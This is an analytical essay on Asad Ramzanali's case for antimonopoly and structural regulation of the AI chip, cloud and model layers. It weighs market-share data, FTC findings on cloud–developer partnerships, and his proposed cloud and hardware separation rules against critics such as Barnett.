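# Asad Ramzanali on antimonopoly and structural regulation of the AI industry

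## Who is Asad Ramzanali, and what is an antimonopoly approach to AI?

Asad Ramzanali directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research centre at Vanderbilt University. He argues that a few companies control the chips, computing and models on which most other AI businesses depend, and that Congress should govern them much as it once governed railroads, banks and telephone networks. This antimonopoly approach combines antitrust law with utility-style regulation (standing rules for firms that control an essential input), industrial policy and public provision to limit private economic power.

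He came to these views after working in the industry. According to Vanderbilt Law School's staff profile, *Asad Ramzanali*, he worked on corporate strategy at the software company Intuit, then managed a programme that funded young financial technology companies. He later served as legislative director to Representative Anna Eshoo, whose district included much of Silicon Valley, and then as chief of staff and deputy director for strategy at the Biden White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. In the Roosevelt Institute's interview *The Race to Regulate New Tech* (2026), he recalls helping to write several technology bills that won praise but did not pass Congress. He calls the result "regulatory debt", comparing it to technical debt in software. Programmers use that term when they have patched a system so often that they ought to rebuild it, and he thinks American technology law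 has reached that state.

### One request, four layers

Ramzanali's analysis starts from the AI stack, the supply chain of AI divided into four layers, each of which depends on the one below: applications, models, cloud computing and chips. The fullest legal account of the stack is *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professors Tejas Narechania of Berkeley and Ganesh Sitaraman, who leads the Accelerator. The paper follows a user's request to ChatGPT for a joke about AI down through the layers. ChatGPT is the application, the only layer the user sees. It passes the request to a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which many applications can run (GPT-4, in the paper's example). The model repeatedly predicts which snippet of text is likely to come next. After "Jack and", for example, "Jill" is more likely than "Heather". The computation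 takes place in a data centre belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured.

Now suppose the user instead goes to a small company that sells a tool for drafting patents. The company has no model of its own, so it pays to use OpenAI's through an API, an interface that lets one company's software use another's service. OpenAI supplies the small company but could also release its own patent tool. One layer down, Microsoft rents computing to OpenAI, has invested in it, and sells its own applications. Economists call it vertical integration when one company owns or controls several layers in this way.

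The cloud layer's main products are infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is rented computing, storage and networking, and platform as a service (PaaS), which provides tools for building software on that infrastructure. The companies that run data centres at the largest scale, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers.

### Antitrust and standing rules

In an antitrust case, an agency or an injured rival sues over a particular company's conduct or planned merger, and a court rules on it, often years later. Under utility-style regulation, a legislature imposes duties on every firm of a certain kind in a sector, such as serving all comers or publishing prices, and those duties apply before anyone has complained.

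Narechania and Sitaraman discuss a case that shows the difference. AT&T sold wholesale broadband lines to rival internet providers at a high price while selling its own retail service cheaply, so the rivals could not compete. In 2009 the Supreme Court rejected the rivals' claim because AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to them wholesale, and so no duty to let them compete on equal terms. A cloud company that overcharged competitors of its own AI model might well escape liability for the same reason. A standing rule of equal treatment would make the price gap itself a violation. Predatory pricing, or selling below cost to drive out a rival, is also hard to prove in an antitrust case, because the plaintiff must show that the seller was likely to recover its losses afterwards. The customers best placed to sue may also be afraid to, because they need the defendant's chips or computing.

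The two professors would keep antitrust and add rules to it, preferably with an expert agency in charge. Their argument is weak on one point, because they praise agencies for responding to politics more readily than courts do but also warn that concentrated industries distort politics through lobbying. An agency that responds to politicians will also be exposed to that lobbying. They concede that a poorly targeted rule can itself keep newcomers out. In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) calls for a new digital regulator because, he argues, no federal agency now has the legal authority or resources to administer such rules.

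The remedies that recur in this literature are these:

- Structural separation is a rule that one company may not own two specified lines of business. It removes the motive for self-preferencing (a supplier favouring its own products, or those of firms it has invested in), and a regulator can enforce it by checking what a company owns.
- Neutrality, or nondiscrimination, is a duty to give similarly situated customers the same access, price and quality of service. The company may keep both businesses, so the regulator has to watch how it behaves, which is harder.
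- Interoperability is the ability of different providers' systems to work together continuously. Telephone companies had to connect their networks, so a customer of a small one could still call everybody.
- Data portability is a customer's ability to take its data to another provider. It lowers the cost of leaving, though the customer may still have to rebuild software around the new supplier's tools.
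- A public option is a service that government provides alongside private ones, at a set price. A public cloud would give researchers and start-ups somewhere else to go, and put some pressure on private prices.
- Industrial policy, in the narrow sense used here, is public investment to build up domestic production in a sector. The CHIPS Act of 2022 committed $52.7 billion to American semiconductor programmes.

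### Where the argument comes from

Narechania and Sitaraman made the case for applying these tools to AI. The Accelerator released a first version of their article in October 2023, and the *Yale Law & Policy Review* published the article in 2024.

Narechania and Sitaraman trace concentration to the technology itself, with different causes at each layer. The smallest chips require lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes, and they cost up to $200 million each. In the cloud, data centres are expensive to build, which keeps competitors out, and customers find it hard to leave. They have to rework their systems, find staff who know the new platform, and perhaps pay an "egress fee" to remove their own data. Some businesses have said they would not switch even for a 20 percent discount. Models are expensive to train, and a model already in use can gather new data from its users,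 which improves the model and attracts more users.

The professors infer from this loop that many fields will support only one or a few foundation models. "A few" seems the safer prediction, because in a 2025 survey that Ramzanali cites, Anthropic led OpenAI in revenue even though OpenAI started earlier. The professors think freely downloadable models do not solve the problem, because anyone who wants to run one at scale still has to rent computing power from the same few cloud providers.

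Narechania and Sitaraman argue that a supplier that competes with its own customers can charge them more, give its own product the better model first, or copy their products. Several companies have accused Amazon's cloud business of copying, and TSMC reportedly put Apple ahead of other buyers during a chip shortage. At the model layer, though, Narechania and Sitaraman mostly describe what providers could do, by analogy with older platforms. They acknowledge that ASML has not obviously abused its position. They also warn that an outage at one cloud could stop dozens of applications at once, that profits would go to a small number of people, and that a handful of models could shape what the public reads.

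Their clearest proposal is to separate the cloud from the models and applications above it, so that a cloud company sells computing as a power company sells electricity. They are reluctant to separate chips from the cloud because a chip designed for particular tasks in a particular data centre may do them better, and they say they don't know whether that benefit outweighs the loss of competition. For the layers that stay joined, they suggest neutrality rules and a common API so that developers could switch models more easily. They also want government to direct subsidies towards smaller firms and consider cooperatives owned by the users of a service.

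They leave open how to enact any of this, whether by statute, agency rule or common law, and Ramzanali's own work starts from that question. In a May 2025 talk, *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ramzanali (2025) said he was writing a paper on how to "tactically" apply the familiar remedies to the cloud, and at what cost. He adds statutory detail, draft legislative text and, later, an argument about financial stability that the 2024 article does not make.

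His main texts appeared within ten months. He testified to a House subcommittee on June 4, 2025. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's list of publications, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, dates "How to Regulate the Cloud" to September 18, 2025, and "AI Neutrality", written with Akhil Rajan, to January 29, 2026. TIME's *Asad Ramzanali* page dates his magazine essay "Break Up Big AI Before It Breaks Us" to October 6, 2025. "After the AI Crash" came out on March 26, 2026.

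### A normal technology, and the railroads

Ramzanali takes a premise from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal" technology, one that is powerful but will bring neither the utopia nor the catastrophe of science fiction. They mean this as a description of AI today, a prediction about its development, and advice on how society should respond. Ramzanali (2025), in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, concludes that ordinary problems have well-tried solutions. He proposes breaking AI into parts, finding the problem in each part, and looking for a tool that has worked before. In his example, policymakers looked at chip design and manufacturing separately and could then see that manufacturing had become concentrated in Taiwan, and Congress responded with the CHIPS Act.

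The advice can hold without the prediction. A cloud company that favours its own model harms a rival just as much whether AI advances slowly or fast. But speed matters to the remedy, and the history Ramzanali relies on unfolded slowly.

That history concerns the railroads. Ramzanali told the subcommittee that the industrial economy of around 1900 also had a stack. He compared coal, the bottom layer, to chips; railroads to the cloud; industrial plants such as steel mills to AI models; and mass-produced goods to applications. From 1867, farmers and small businesses in the Grange movement pressed states to outlaw discriminatory pricing, such as charging more for a short haul than for a long one. After courts struck down the state laws, Congress passed its own law in 1887 and created the Interstate Commerce Commission to enforce it. By 1900, six railroads had captured 90 percent of the market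 in anthracite, a hard coal, and in 1906 Congress addressed ownership with the Hepburn Act. Later laws kept railroads out of the steamboat business (1912) and trucking (1940).

The analogy is good on the point that matters most to him, which is that a company in the middle of the chain owned something everyone else needed, bought into the next layer, and then had a reason to mistreat its competitors there. Rules requiring equal treatment came first, and limits on ownership followed.

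The comparison with railroads is weaker in other respects. A mine beside a single railway line had no other way to ship its coal, while a new software company can choose among three large clouds, though it may struggle to switch later. Railroad ownership of a mine did not improve the coal, but a chip may run better when one company designs it together with the data centre. The legal precedent is also less settled than the testimony suggests. Ramzanali says the Hepburn Act required railroads to divest their coal holdings, but Narechania and Sitaraman describe a ban on carrying the goods of any company in which the railroad had a stake. Such a ban gives a railroad a strong reason to sell its mines but does not order it to, so it is a looser model for a forced break-up. Nearly forty years also passed between the first Grange campaigns and the Hepburn Act, though Ramzanali can fairly answer that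 this is a reason to start early.

### The crash argument and the work with Sitaraman

The financial argument grew out of conversations at the Accelerator in late 2025. Ramzanali told The Capitol Forum that commentators were then debating whether AI was a bubble, and that he and his colleagues began asking what harm one would do. He puts the hyperscalers' planned capital spending for 2026 at about $700 billion, including Meta and Oracle, and cites an estimate by J.P. Morgan analysts that the industry would need $650 billion in annual revenue to justify its investment over five years. Some of the money returns to the company that invested it. A chip or cloud company buys shares in an AI developer, which spends the proceeds on that company's chips or computing, so the supplier's sales rise with demand it has paid for itself. If the developer fails, the supplier loses both a customer and the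 value of its stake in the developer.

On this view, separation would limit the spread of financial trouble as well as protect competitors. Suppliers would no longer hold stakes in the developers they sell to, and developers would have to persuade outside investors to fund them. The financial protection would only be partial, because Ramzanali expects that shareholders might reinvest the suppliers' profits in AI, though more widely, and much of the danger he describes comes from debt, for which he proposes other measures.

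He and Sitaraman argued for preparing early in *We Must Prepare For an AI Bubble Now* (2026), an essay TIME published on the same day as the crash paper. They draw three lessons from the 2008 financial crisis. The government rescued banks but did little for homeowners. Congress added complicated rules to the existing financial system, whereas the New Deal had set simple limits on what banks could do. And hardly anyone responsible was punished or even lost influence. Their best evidence for planning ahead is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Elizabeth Warren had proposed before the crisis, so the idea was ready when Congress wanted one. This is only one example, and they note that the second Trump administration has been trying to close the bureau.

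In the essay, the two also sound more certain that a crash will come than Ramzanali does alone. They discuss what to do "if—and indeed, when" it comes, while he said in an interview for Tech Policy Press, *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, that his project had started with an "if". A second joint work, "Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience", was forthcoming from the research organisation RAND in March 2026. Ramzanali cites it on the likelihood that employers would increase surveillance of workers after a crash.

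## How concentrated is the AI stack, and does the concentration do harm?

Ramzanali's case for utility-style rules rests partly on market shares. In "After the AI Crash", he calls the markets for chips, cloud computing and foundation models "highly concentrated". He puts Nvidia's share of AI chips at up to 95 percent. Amazon has 29 percent of cloud revenue, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent. Anthropic has 40 percent of the foundation model market, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent.

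The chip estimate comes from a June 2024 CNBC article, and the cloud shares come from November 2025 data from the market research firm Synergy. The model shares come from a December 2025 report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and so has an interest in figures that put Anthropic first.

### Working out the index

Antitrust agencies usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of every company's squared percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000. The 2023 Merger Guidelines of the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800.

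Chips are far above the 1,800 threshold, since Nvidia's estimated 95 percent share alone contributes 9,025. That estimate is old, and it counts only chips sold, which leaves out those that Google and Amazon design for themselves and rent out through their clouds. But Nvidia's share would have to fall to about 42 percent before its square dropped below 1,800. Foundation models are also above the threshold. The three leaders contribute 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770, and the companies that share the other 12 percent can add at most 144.

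By contrast, the cloud, the layer for which Ramzanali has drafted legislation, probably falls short of "highly concentrated" on his own figures. Its three leaders contribute 841 + 400 + 169 = 1,410 points, so to reach 1,800 the smaller companies would have to supply another 390 from the remaining 38 percent of the market. Ten equal companies would add only 144. Reaching the threshold would take about three more companies nearly as large as Google's cloud.

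The cloud market has also become less concentrated. In *How to Regulate the Cloud*, Ramzanali (2025) used earlier Synergy shares of 31, 24 and 11 percent, which contribute 1,658 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. He labels them as late 2024, but the Synergy release he cites is from February 2024.

The result depends on how one defines the market. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, give 2021 shares for infrastructure as a service alone, without the software tools that Synergy includes. The five largest companies in their data contribute 2,136 points to the concentration index, enough to exceed the threshold. These figures are worldwide, and a customer who can't use a Chinese provider has fewer choices than they suggest.

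Ramzanali describes the Menlo figures as shares of foundation-model revenue, but that label is too broad because Menlo was studying business customers. The shares don't fit the 2025 revenues he gives elsewhere in the paper, $13 billion for OpenAI and $4 billion for Anthropic. Among consumers the order is very different. *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 75 percent of American chatbot use in December 2025, and Anthropic's Claude is not among the four services it lists.

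| Market | Shares of the largest companies or services | HHI from these alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2024 | Nvidia up to 95% | up to 9,025 |
| Cloud, 2025 | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | 1,410 |
| Infrastructure as a service, 2021 | Amazon 39%, Microsoft 21%, Alibaba 10%, Google 7%, Huawei 5% | 2,136 |
| Models, business customers, 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,770 |
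| Chatbots in the US, December 2025 | ChatGPT 75%, Copilot 9.4%, Perplexity 7.4%, Gemini almost 6% | about 5,800 |

Both measures of the model layer show high concentration, but they show different companies in the lead, and the lead can change quickly. According to Ramzanali, OpenAI and Anthropic were each reporting revenue at a rate of $19 billion a year by March 2026. This makes it harder to argue that one company has lasting control of the layer, though two or three companies could still share control for a long time.

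### Five problems in the cloud market

A high concentration index is a reason for an agency to look more closely at a merger, but it doesn't show that anyone has overcharged a customer or shut out a rival. Ramzanali addresses harm by describing five features of the cloud market and how each could cause it.

Few companies can enter the market because specialised chips and energy are expensive and scarce, and because large data centres cost less to run per customer. Customers therefore have few alternatives when prices rise. Ramzanali cites Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which found profits well above what it would expect in a competitive market even as the cost of computing fell. This is his best evidence of harm to customers in general, but Ofcom's study dates from October 2023, before most of the spending on AI data centres.

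Vertical integration gives a cloud company such as Microsoft a conflict of interest. If two AI developers rent computing power from it and it has a stake in only one, it gains when that one outcompetes the other. It could favor that developer by charging it less, giving it chips sooner, or listing its models more prominently in the catalogue it offers to business customers.

Ramzanali uses "conglomerate effects" to mean the leverage a cloud company gets from its parent's other businesses. Amazon reportedly would not carry HBO Max on its Fire TV devices unless WarnerMedia, which owned the streaming service, also extended its cloud contract with Amazon. WarnerMedia may have had good alternatives to Amazon for cloud computing, but it had no other way to reach Fire TV owners.

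Cloud customers also struggle to compare real prices, because large customers negotiate private discounts in return for promising to spend a certain amount, and start-ups receive credits to spend on computing. The French competition authority observed that credits reach companies just as they are making long-term technical choices, and a small cloud provider can't afford to give away as much. Discounts still lower prices, though, and they do harm only if customers pay for them later or if smaller providers stop competing.

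Whether customers pay later depends on switching costs, which Narechania and Sitaraman also stress. Some cloud providers have announced an end to egress fees, but Ramzanali says Microsoft charges more for Office licences when a customer moves data out of Azure. He accepts that part of the difficulty is technical, because moving a very large dataset takes time and money whoever owns the data centre. A rule could remove the fees, but moving the data would still take time.

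These features work together. A start-up might choose a cloud provider because of its credits, build its product around that provider's tools, and find two years later that the provider sells a competing product. Ramzanali has good evidence for most of the individual steps, but less evidence of how often the whole sequence happens.

### What the FTC found in the partnerships

Ramzanali relies heavily on the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) for evidence on vertical integration. In January 2024 the commission ordered five companies to provide information about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Press reports and company statements put Microsoft's investment at $13.75 billion, Amazon's at $8 billion and Google's at $2.55 billion. FTC staff studied internal documents submitted up to September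 2024 and published their findings in January 2025. They did not judge whether anyone had broken the law.

The staff found that the cloud companies had received stakes in the developers or rights to their revenue, and that the developers had promised to spend much of the money invested in them on their investors' computing. At least one contract stopped a developer from releasing a new model on its own before the model was available on its partner's cloud. The cloud companies also saw the developers' confidential technical and financial information. One cloud company internally described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model could compete. This is good evidence for the conflict of interest that worries Ramzanali, since the investor was learning from a company it planned to compete with.

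Leaving a partner was slow as well as expensive. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later.

The evidence on prices and chips is weaker than Ramzanali suggests. He writes that cloud providers gave preferential pricing to business partners, especially the developers they had invested in. FTC staff found partner discounts much larger than some advertised ones. But they had not asked what other big customers paid under private contracts, so they could not tell whether partners got a better deal than an unrelated company that bought as much.

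He also writes that one cloud company gave a start-up lower priority for scarce chips to serve a large AI partner. The page he cites describes a more general shortage. In 2023 a cloud company wrote that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed chips for short periods and could not sign long contracts. Another internal document included a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of the chips. Staff thought the partnerships' demand might have left less for others, but did not know whether supply had improved since. So start-ups were unable to get chips, but a company with too few chips might prefer customers with long contracts whether or not it owned part of them.

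The commissioners disagreed about how much to infer from the study. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in a press release that such partnerships can deprive start-ups of key inputs. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported publication but objected to the section on possible effects, which contains the passage about scarce chips. He told readers to skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism", because a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions. He still wanted the agency to prevent large technology companies from using control over AI developers to weaken a competitive threat.

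### Do the exclusive pairings still hold?

In August 2025, Ramzanali found that each leading model was built into the catalogues of only those cloud providers that had a financial stake in its developer. Microsoft had GPT-5, Amazon had Claude, and Google had Claude and Gemini Pro. Customers could still reach the models in other ways, but doing so took more work.

These ties have loosened. That same month, Oracle agreed to offer Gemini to its cloud customers, according to Barnett. He also describes how Microsoft lost its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing. In January 2025 the two companies replaced it with a right of first refusal, which let Microsoft match a rival's offer, and in October they dropped that too. By then, OpenAI had signed contracts with Oracle, Google and CoreWeave, a newer company that specialises in AI computing. By March 2026, Ramzanali himself listed Amazon as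 a shareholder in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Barnett's evidence is mostly about whether OpenAI must buy its computing exclusively from one provider. OpenAI's freedom to buy computing from Google does not give Google the right to sell OpenAI's best models to its own customers. A business that has built everything on Google's cloud cares more about whether it can get those models there.

### The case for the partnerships

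Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks the partnerships are an efficient division of labour. A model developer has rare expertise but needs billions of dollars before it has reliable revenue, and a cloud company can supply the money and the data centres. Without Microsoft, he argues, OpenAI might have remained a little-known start-up and Google would have faced less competition. Anyone who calls the deal harmful should explain how OpenAI could have entered as quickly without it.

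He also doubts that a powerful cloud company gains much by extending its power into models. Chicago School economists and lawyers developed this argument from the 1950s onwards. Suppose customers will pay at most $100 for an AI service, competing developers need $40 to cover their costs, and only one company sells the computing. That company can charge $60 for computing and take the whole surplus without owning a developer. If it buys one and raises the total price above $100, it loses customers. On this reasoning, a cloud company that expands into models probably does so because it can work more efficiently that way.

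Barnett accepts an important exception, which is that a company can use integration to deny rivals something they need. The government said Microsoft did this in the 1990s by impeding Netscape's access to the main channels for distributing web browsers. He thinks AI partnerships are unlikely to have this effect because they leave developers free to work with others. Microsoft has also invested in many AI companies, though his totals conflict, with about 96 in his text and 25 in his table.

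His point about finance is persuasive for the early years but less so now. Microsoft was the only investor in OpenAI's $10 billion round in 2023, and it is hard to name another company that would have taken its place. But by Barnett's own count, 15 investors joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in 2024 and 16 joined a round in 2025. If developers can raise money elsewhere, a ban on investment by their suppliers would hurt them less than it once would have. The contracts also took more than five years to become less exclusive, so the change isn't evidence that exclusivity did no harm in the meantime.

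The wider case for leaving the industry alone rests on falling prices, new companies and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Ramzanali acknowledges that computing has become cheaper. OpenAI has undercut Microsoft, its own investor, by selling ChatGPT to businesses at a discount. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built its R1 model partly from models that Meta and Alibaba had released. Barnett compares this to how Google's open Android system displaced Nokia's phone software, whose market share fell from 37 percent in 2009 to 4 percent in 2014.

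These facts count against the idea of a permanent monopoly in models, but they are a weaker defense of the cloud companies. Prices can fall while profits stay high if costs fall faster, which is roughly what Ofcom described. Barnett cites an estimate that puts DeepSeek's full costs at about $500 million, so entry remains expensive. Some of the new clouds also depend on the companies they are supposed to challenge. In 2025 CoreWeave had Nvidia as an investor and Microsoft as a customer.

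### How long should regulators wait?

Stucke and Ezrachi take a position between Ramzanali and Barnett. They fear that a few companies will control several layers of the stack, helped by the same feedback loop of data and users that Narechania and Sitaraman describe. OpenAI's terms also forbade customers to use its output to build competing models, though a business could use the model to disrupt other industries, such as banking or education.

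But they say this outcome is "not preordained", because developers might come to need less data and computing, open models might improve, and customers might find it easy to switch between models. The two scholars want agencies to consider structural separation more often, but do not prescribe it for every layer. Much of their market evidence is from 2024, and some of the changes they hoped for have since begun.

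Part of this disagreement is about facts that an agency could establish. It could ask cloud providers what comparable customers pay, which customers waited for chips and for how long, and how many tried to leave and gave up. The answers would show whether suppliers favour the developers they partly own, a claim on which much of Ramzanali's argument depends. The FTC had the power to demand this information but looked at only three partnerships.

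Barnett agrees with Stucke and Ezrachi that the market is young, but they draw opposite conclusions about when to act, and better data would not settle the disagreement. Barnett worries that early rules would stop deals that bring new developers into the market, and that nobody would notice the companies that never started. Stucke and Ezrachi think agencies waited too long with search engines and social networks, and that it is much easier to keep a market open than to reopen it. Ramzanali's evidence justifies early action more clearly in chips, where one company is far ahead, than in models, where the leader has already changed in at least one part of the market. In the cloud, his case depends on switching costs and conflicts of interest, because market shares alone are not enough to justify early action.

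### Would more rivals make AI less safe?

Another objection is that regulation might make AI more dangerous by increasing competition. If several developers have models of similar quality, one that delays a release for further testing may lose customers to the others. Stucke and Ezrachi share this worry, although they favour stronger enforcement. They say companies are already rushing out models with known faults, and warn of a "race to the bottom". They ask enforcers to consider what kind of competition their actions encourage, but give no test for telling good competition from bad.

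Keeping the market concentrated would offer limited protection, because three large developers can also race each other. The remedies might have opposite effects on the race. Equal access to computing would help more developers enter, while separation could slow the race. Ramzanali expects independent chip and cloud companies to have much less reason to subsidise AI development. He makes this point about financial risk, but less subsidy would also mean less money for training ever larger models.

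Developers could instead agree to slow down together, but antitrust law is an obstacle because an agreement between competitors to delay their products restricts output. A good motive may not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defence and said that arguments for exempting an industry from competition should be made to Congress.

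A statutory exemption would therefore give developers more certainty than a promise that their intentions were good. But companies that together hold most of the market could use a joint pause to protect themselves from newer rivals. Congress could reduce that risk by limiting the exemption to specified safety measures and requiring an agency to approve each agreement before it took effect. Sharing safety test results raises fewer problems because each company can still decide when to release its model.

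## Which companies would he break up, and where would he divide them?

Structural separation is the strongest remedy Ramzanali proposes. In September 2025 he wanted to stop companies that rent out computing power from owning AI software. In March 2026 he went further and proposed that companies making AI software should not own the hardware it runs on, even if they don't rent any of it out.

### The cloud rule and the hardware rule

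Ramzanali attached draft legislation for the cloud rule to "How to Regulate the Cloud". A company that sells IaaS or PaaS would have twelve months to give up any business that makes, sells or uses AI models, AI applications or software as a service (finished programs that customers use over the internet, such as web-based email). He treats IaaS and PaaS as one business because he thinks nobody could separate them at present.

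The draft counts 25 percent of a company's shares or profits as control. It also covers smaller stakes that bring confidential information or a say in strategy, which could include Google's reported stake of about 14 percent in Anthropic. The separated companies could not share staff or directors, since someone who worked for both could carry one company's plans to the other. Ramzanali's ban would apply automatically, whereas earlier bills in Congress, such as the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, would have left the FTC to decide which platforms had to separate.

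He exempts companies that run data centres only for themselves. Businesses of every size do this, and those that don't sell cloud services have no cloud customers to treat unfairly. He acknowledges that the exemption lets Meta keep building its own AI data centres.

The hardware rule, which Ramzanali sets out in "After the AI Crash", has no such exemption. He calls it a "Glass-Steagall for AI", after the 1933 law that separated commercial banks from investment banks. A company that develops AI models, or software that uses AI, could not design chips, run a cloud business, or own data centres, chip factories, power generation or water supply. It could still buy computing from a separate cloud company. He describes the rule in only a few pages and provides no draft text, so some of its effects are uncertain.

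The table applies both rules to six companies. The cloud column contains inferences about what his draft would require. The hardware column follows his own list of break-ups, except for Meta, which is not on his list.

| Company | Cloud rule (2025) | Hardware rule (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Separates Google Cloud from Gemini, Search and its other AI software; the cloud company cannot hold the Anthropic stake | Keeps its software; sells Google Cloud and its chip, energy, connectivity and data centre divisions |
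| Amazon | Separates its cloud business, AWS, from its shops, Alexa and AI models; AWS cannot hold the Anthropic stake | AWS leaves with the chips, energy and data centres, but without shares in Anthropic or OpenAI; Amazon.com keeps its Nova Act model |
| Microsoft | Separates Azure from Office, Copilot and GitHub; Azure cannot hold the OpenAI stake | Azure leaves with the data centres, chips and energy |
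| Nvidia | Keeps its chips; chooses between its small cloud service and its AI software and investments | Sells its stakes in dozens of model and application companies |
| OpenAI | May have to sell its shares in CoreWeave | Leaves data centre ventures such as Stargate; sells its shares in CoreWeave and the chip designer AMD; keeps its coding tool Codex and its start-up fund |
| Meta | Sells nothing | Probably sells its data centres and chip design |

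OpenAI appears in the cloud column because the draft's definition of a cloud provider includes anyone with a beneficial interest in one. If its CoreWeave shares give it influence or confidential information, OpenAI would count as a cloud provider and could not also own its models. Ramzanali's list for the hardware rule also includes SpaceX, which would have to undo its merger with the AI developer xAI or give up its planned data centres in space.

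The cloud rule, read literally, goes further than he probably intends. It covers any business that makes an AI model "available", so an independent AWS could not offer Claude in its catalogue even after giving up its Anthropic shares. Customers would have to go to Anthropic directly. Congress could fix this by letting cloud companies resell models from developers they have no stake in.

Under the cloud rule, Alphabet could keep data centres that serve only Search and Gemini, but would have to give up the business that rents computing to others. The hardware rule would require it to give up both, so it would have to rent computing for its own search engine.

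It makes an even larger difference to Meta, which develops models, puts AI into Facebook and owns data centres. Ramzanali leaves Meta off his list of break-ups, but he calls the list illustrative and elsewhere names Meta as a vertically integrated company, so he probably doesn't mean to exempt it. But it can be hard to say who owns a data centre. Meta's $27 billion site in Louisiana belongs to a separate company that Meta set up with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. That company borrowed the money on the basis of Meta's commitment to buy from it, and neither the site nor the debt appears on Meta's balance sheet. A ban on owning data centres would encourage more deals like this, which Ramzanali lists among the causes of a possible crash.

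### Where does AI software begin?

Both rules allow a company to own models and applications together. Ramzanali also describes a finer division into chips, cloud, models and applications, citing his October 2025 essay "Break Up Big AI Before It Breaks Us". According to the summary TIME printed with the essay, companies that own the whole stack "stop competing and start colluding". His evidence does not support a charge that strong, because a cloud company can favour its own model without any agreement with a competitor.

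By March 2026 he thought splitting models from applications might be too difficult. The markets were still changing, he wrote, and developers were producing some of their best work by building applications such as ChatGPT and Claude Code around their own models. This is a reasonable concession, but it leaves the small company with the patent-drafting tool dependent on a developer that may compete with it. He would protect that company with neutrality rules instead.

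He does draw a boundary around "software that uses or embeds AI", but it is too wide to work as written. The hardware rule would cover a power company that owns power stations and writes its own AI software to forecast demand. It would also cover a bank that runs a fraud detection model in its own data centre, and Apple, which designs chips and sells phones with AI features. None of these companies raises the problems he describes, but the rule has no minimum size and no exception for a company's own use.

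An exception for AI that a company uses only internally would exempt the power company and the bank. The rule would still cover Meta, which offers AI to the public, but it would also cover a carmaker that sells driver-assistance software and owns a data centre. Congress would probably need a size threshold as well, perhaps based on computing capacity. Ramzanali rejected a threshold for the cloud rule because hardly any small businesses sell cloud computing, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a rule that could reach almost any large company.

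### Conflicts of interest and a possible crash

The cloud rule follows from the conflict of interest that the FTC documented in the AI partnerships. A cloud company with no AI business gains nothing by using a customer's confidential information against that customer. It might still favour its biggest customers, but it would have no AI product of its own to protect.

That argument doesn't justify breaking up Meta, which has no cloud customers. Ramzanali bases the hardware rule on the danger of a financial crash. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle made about $379 billion in capital investments in 2025. He compares the roughly $700 billion they planned for 2026 with 2025 revenues of $13 billion at OpenAI and $4 billion at Anthropic. The investing companies have begun to borrow, and their combined long-term debt rose from $211 billion to $296 billion in a year.

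The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the $700 billion includes projects such as Amazon's warehouses, and the cloud companies have many customers besides these two developers. The developers' revenue has also grown quickly. The annual rates they reported by March 2026 add up to about $38 billion, more than twice their 2025 revenue, though an annual rate only projects recent sales over a full year.

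This growth suggests that customers do want AI. But $38 billion is about 6 percent of the $650 billion a year that J.P. Morgan's analysts think the industry needs, and revenue would have to double four more times to come close. Forecasts from February 2026 showed OpenAI spending more cash than it took in until 2030. The crash argument now depends more on whether revenue can grow fast enough to repay the investment than on whether there is demand.

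Circular investment makes this harder to judge, because sales that a supplier has funded itself are poor evidence of what independent customers would pay. Suppliers have long lent to customers, and during the dot-com boom the equipment makers Lucent, Nortel and Cisco financed more than $10 billion of their customers' purchases. Ramzanali thinks buying shares in unprofitable customers on this scale is new. Shares are safer than loans for a struggling developer, because it doesn't have to repay shareholders, but the supplier can still lose its whole stake.

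The hardware rule would break some of these circles and leave others intact. Nvidia would have to sell its shares in OpenAI, but it could keep its shares in CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips, because both companies are on the hardware side. CoreWeave is also one of the weaker companies in the chain, with $14 billion of debt and $5 billion of revenue in 2025. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), Ramzanali says he doesn't expect Nvidia or Google to become insolvent. He worries more that a company like CoreWeave or the owner of Meta's Louisiana site will fail and turn out to be linked to all the others.

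Separation could create more companies of that kind. AWS could probably stand alone, since it earns about 60 percent of Amazon's operating income, but a new owner of Meta's data centres would depend on Meta for revenue and have no advertising profits to draw on in a bad year. Ramzanali would answer that independent owners would build more cautiously. He also proposes a ban on circular share purchases, which would take effect if those purchases help cause a crash. That ban would cover Nvidia's stake in CoreWeave without dividing Alphabet or Meta, so it addresses the financial danger better than the hardware rule does.

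### Coal, banks and IBM

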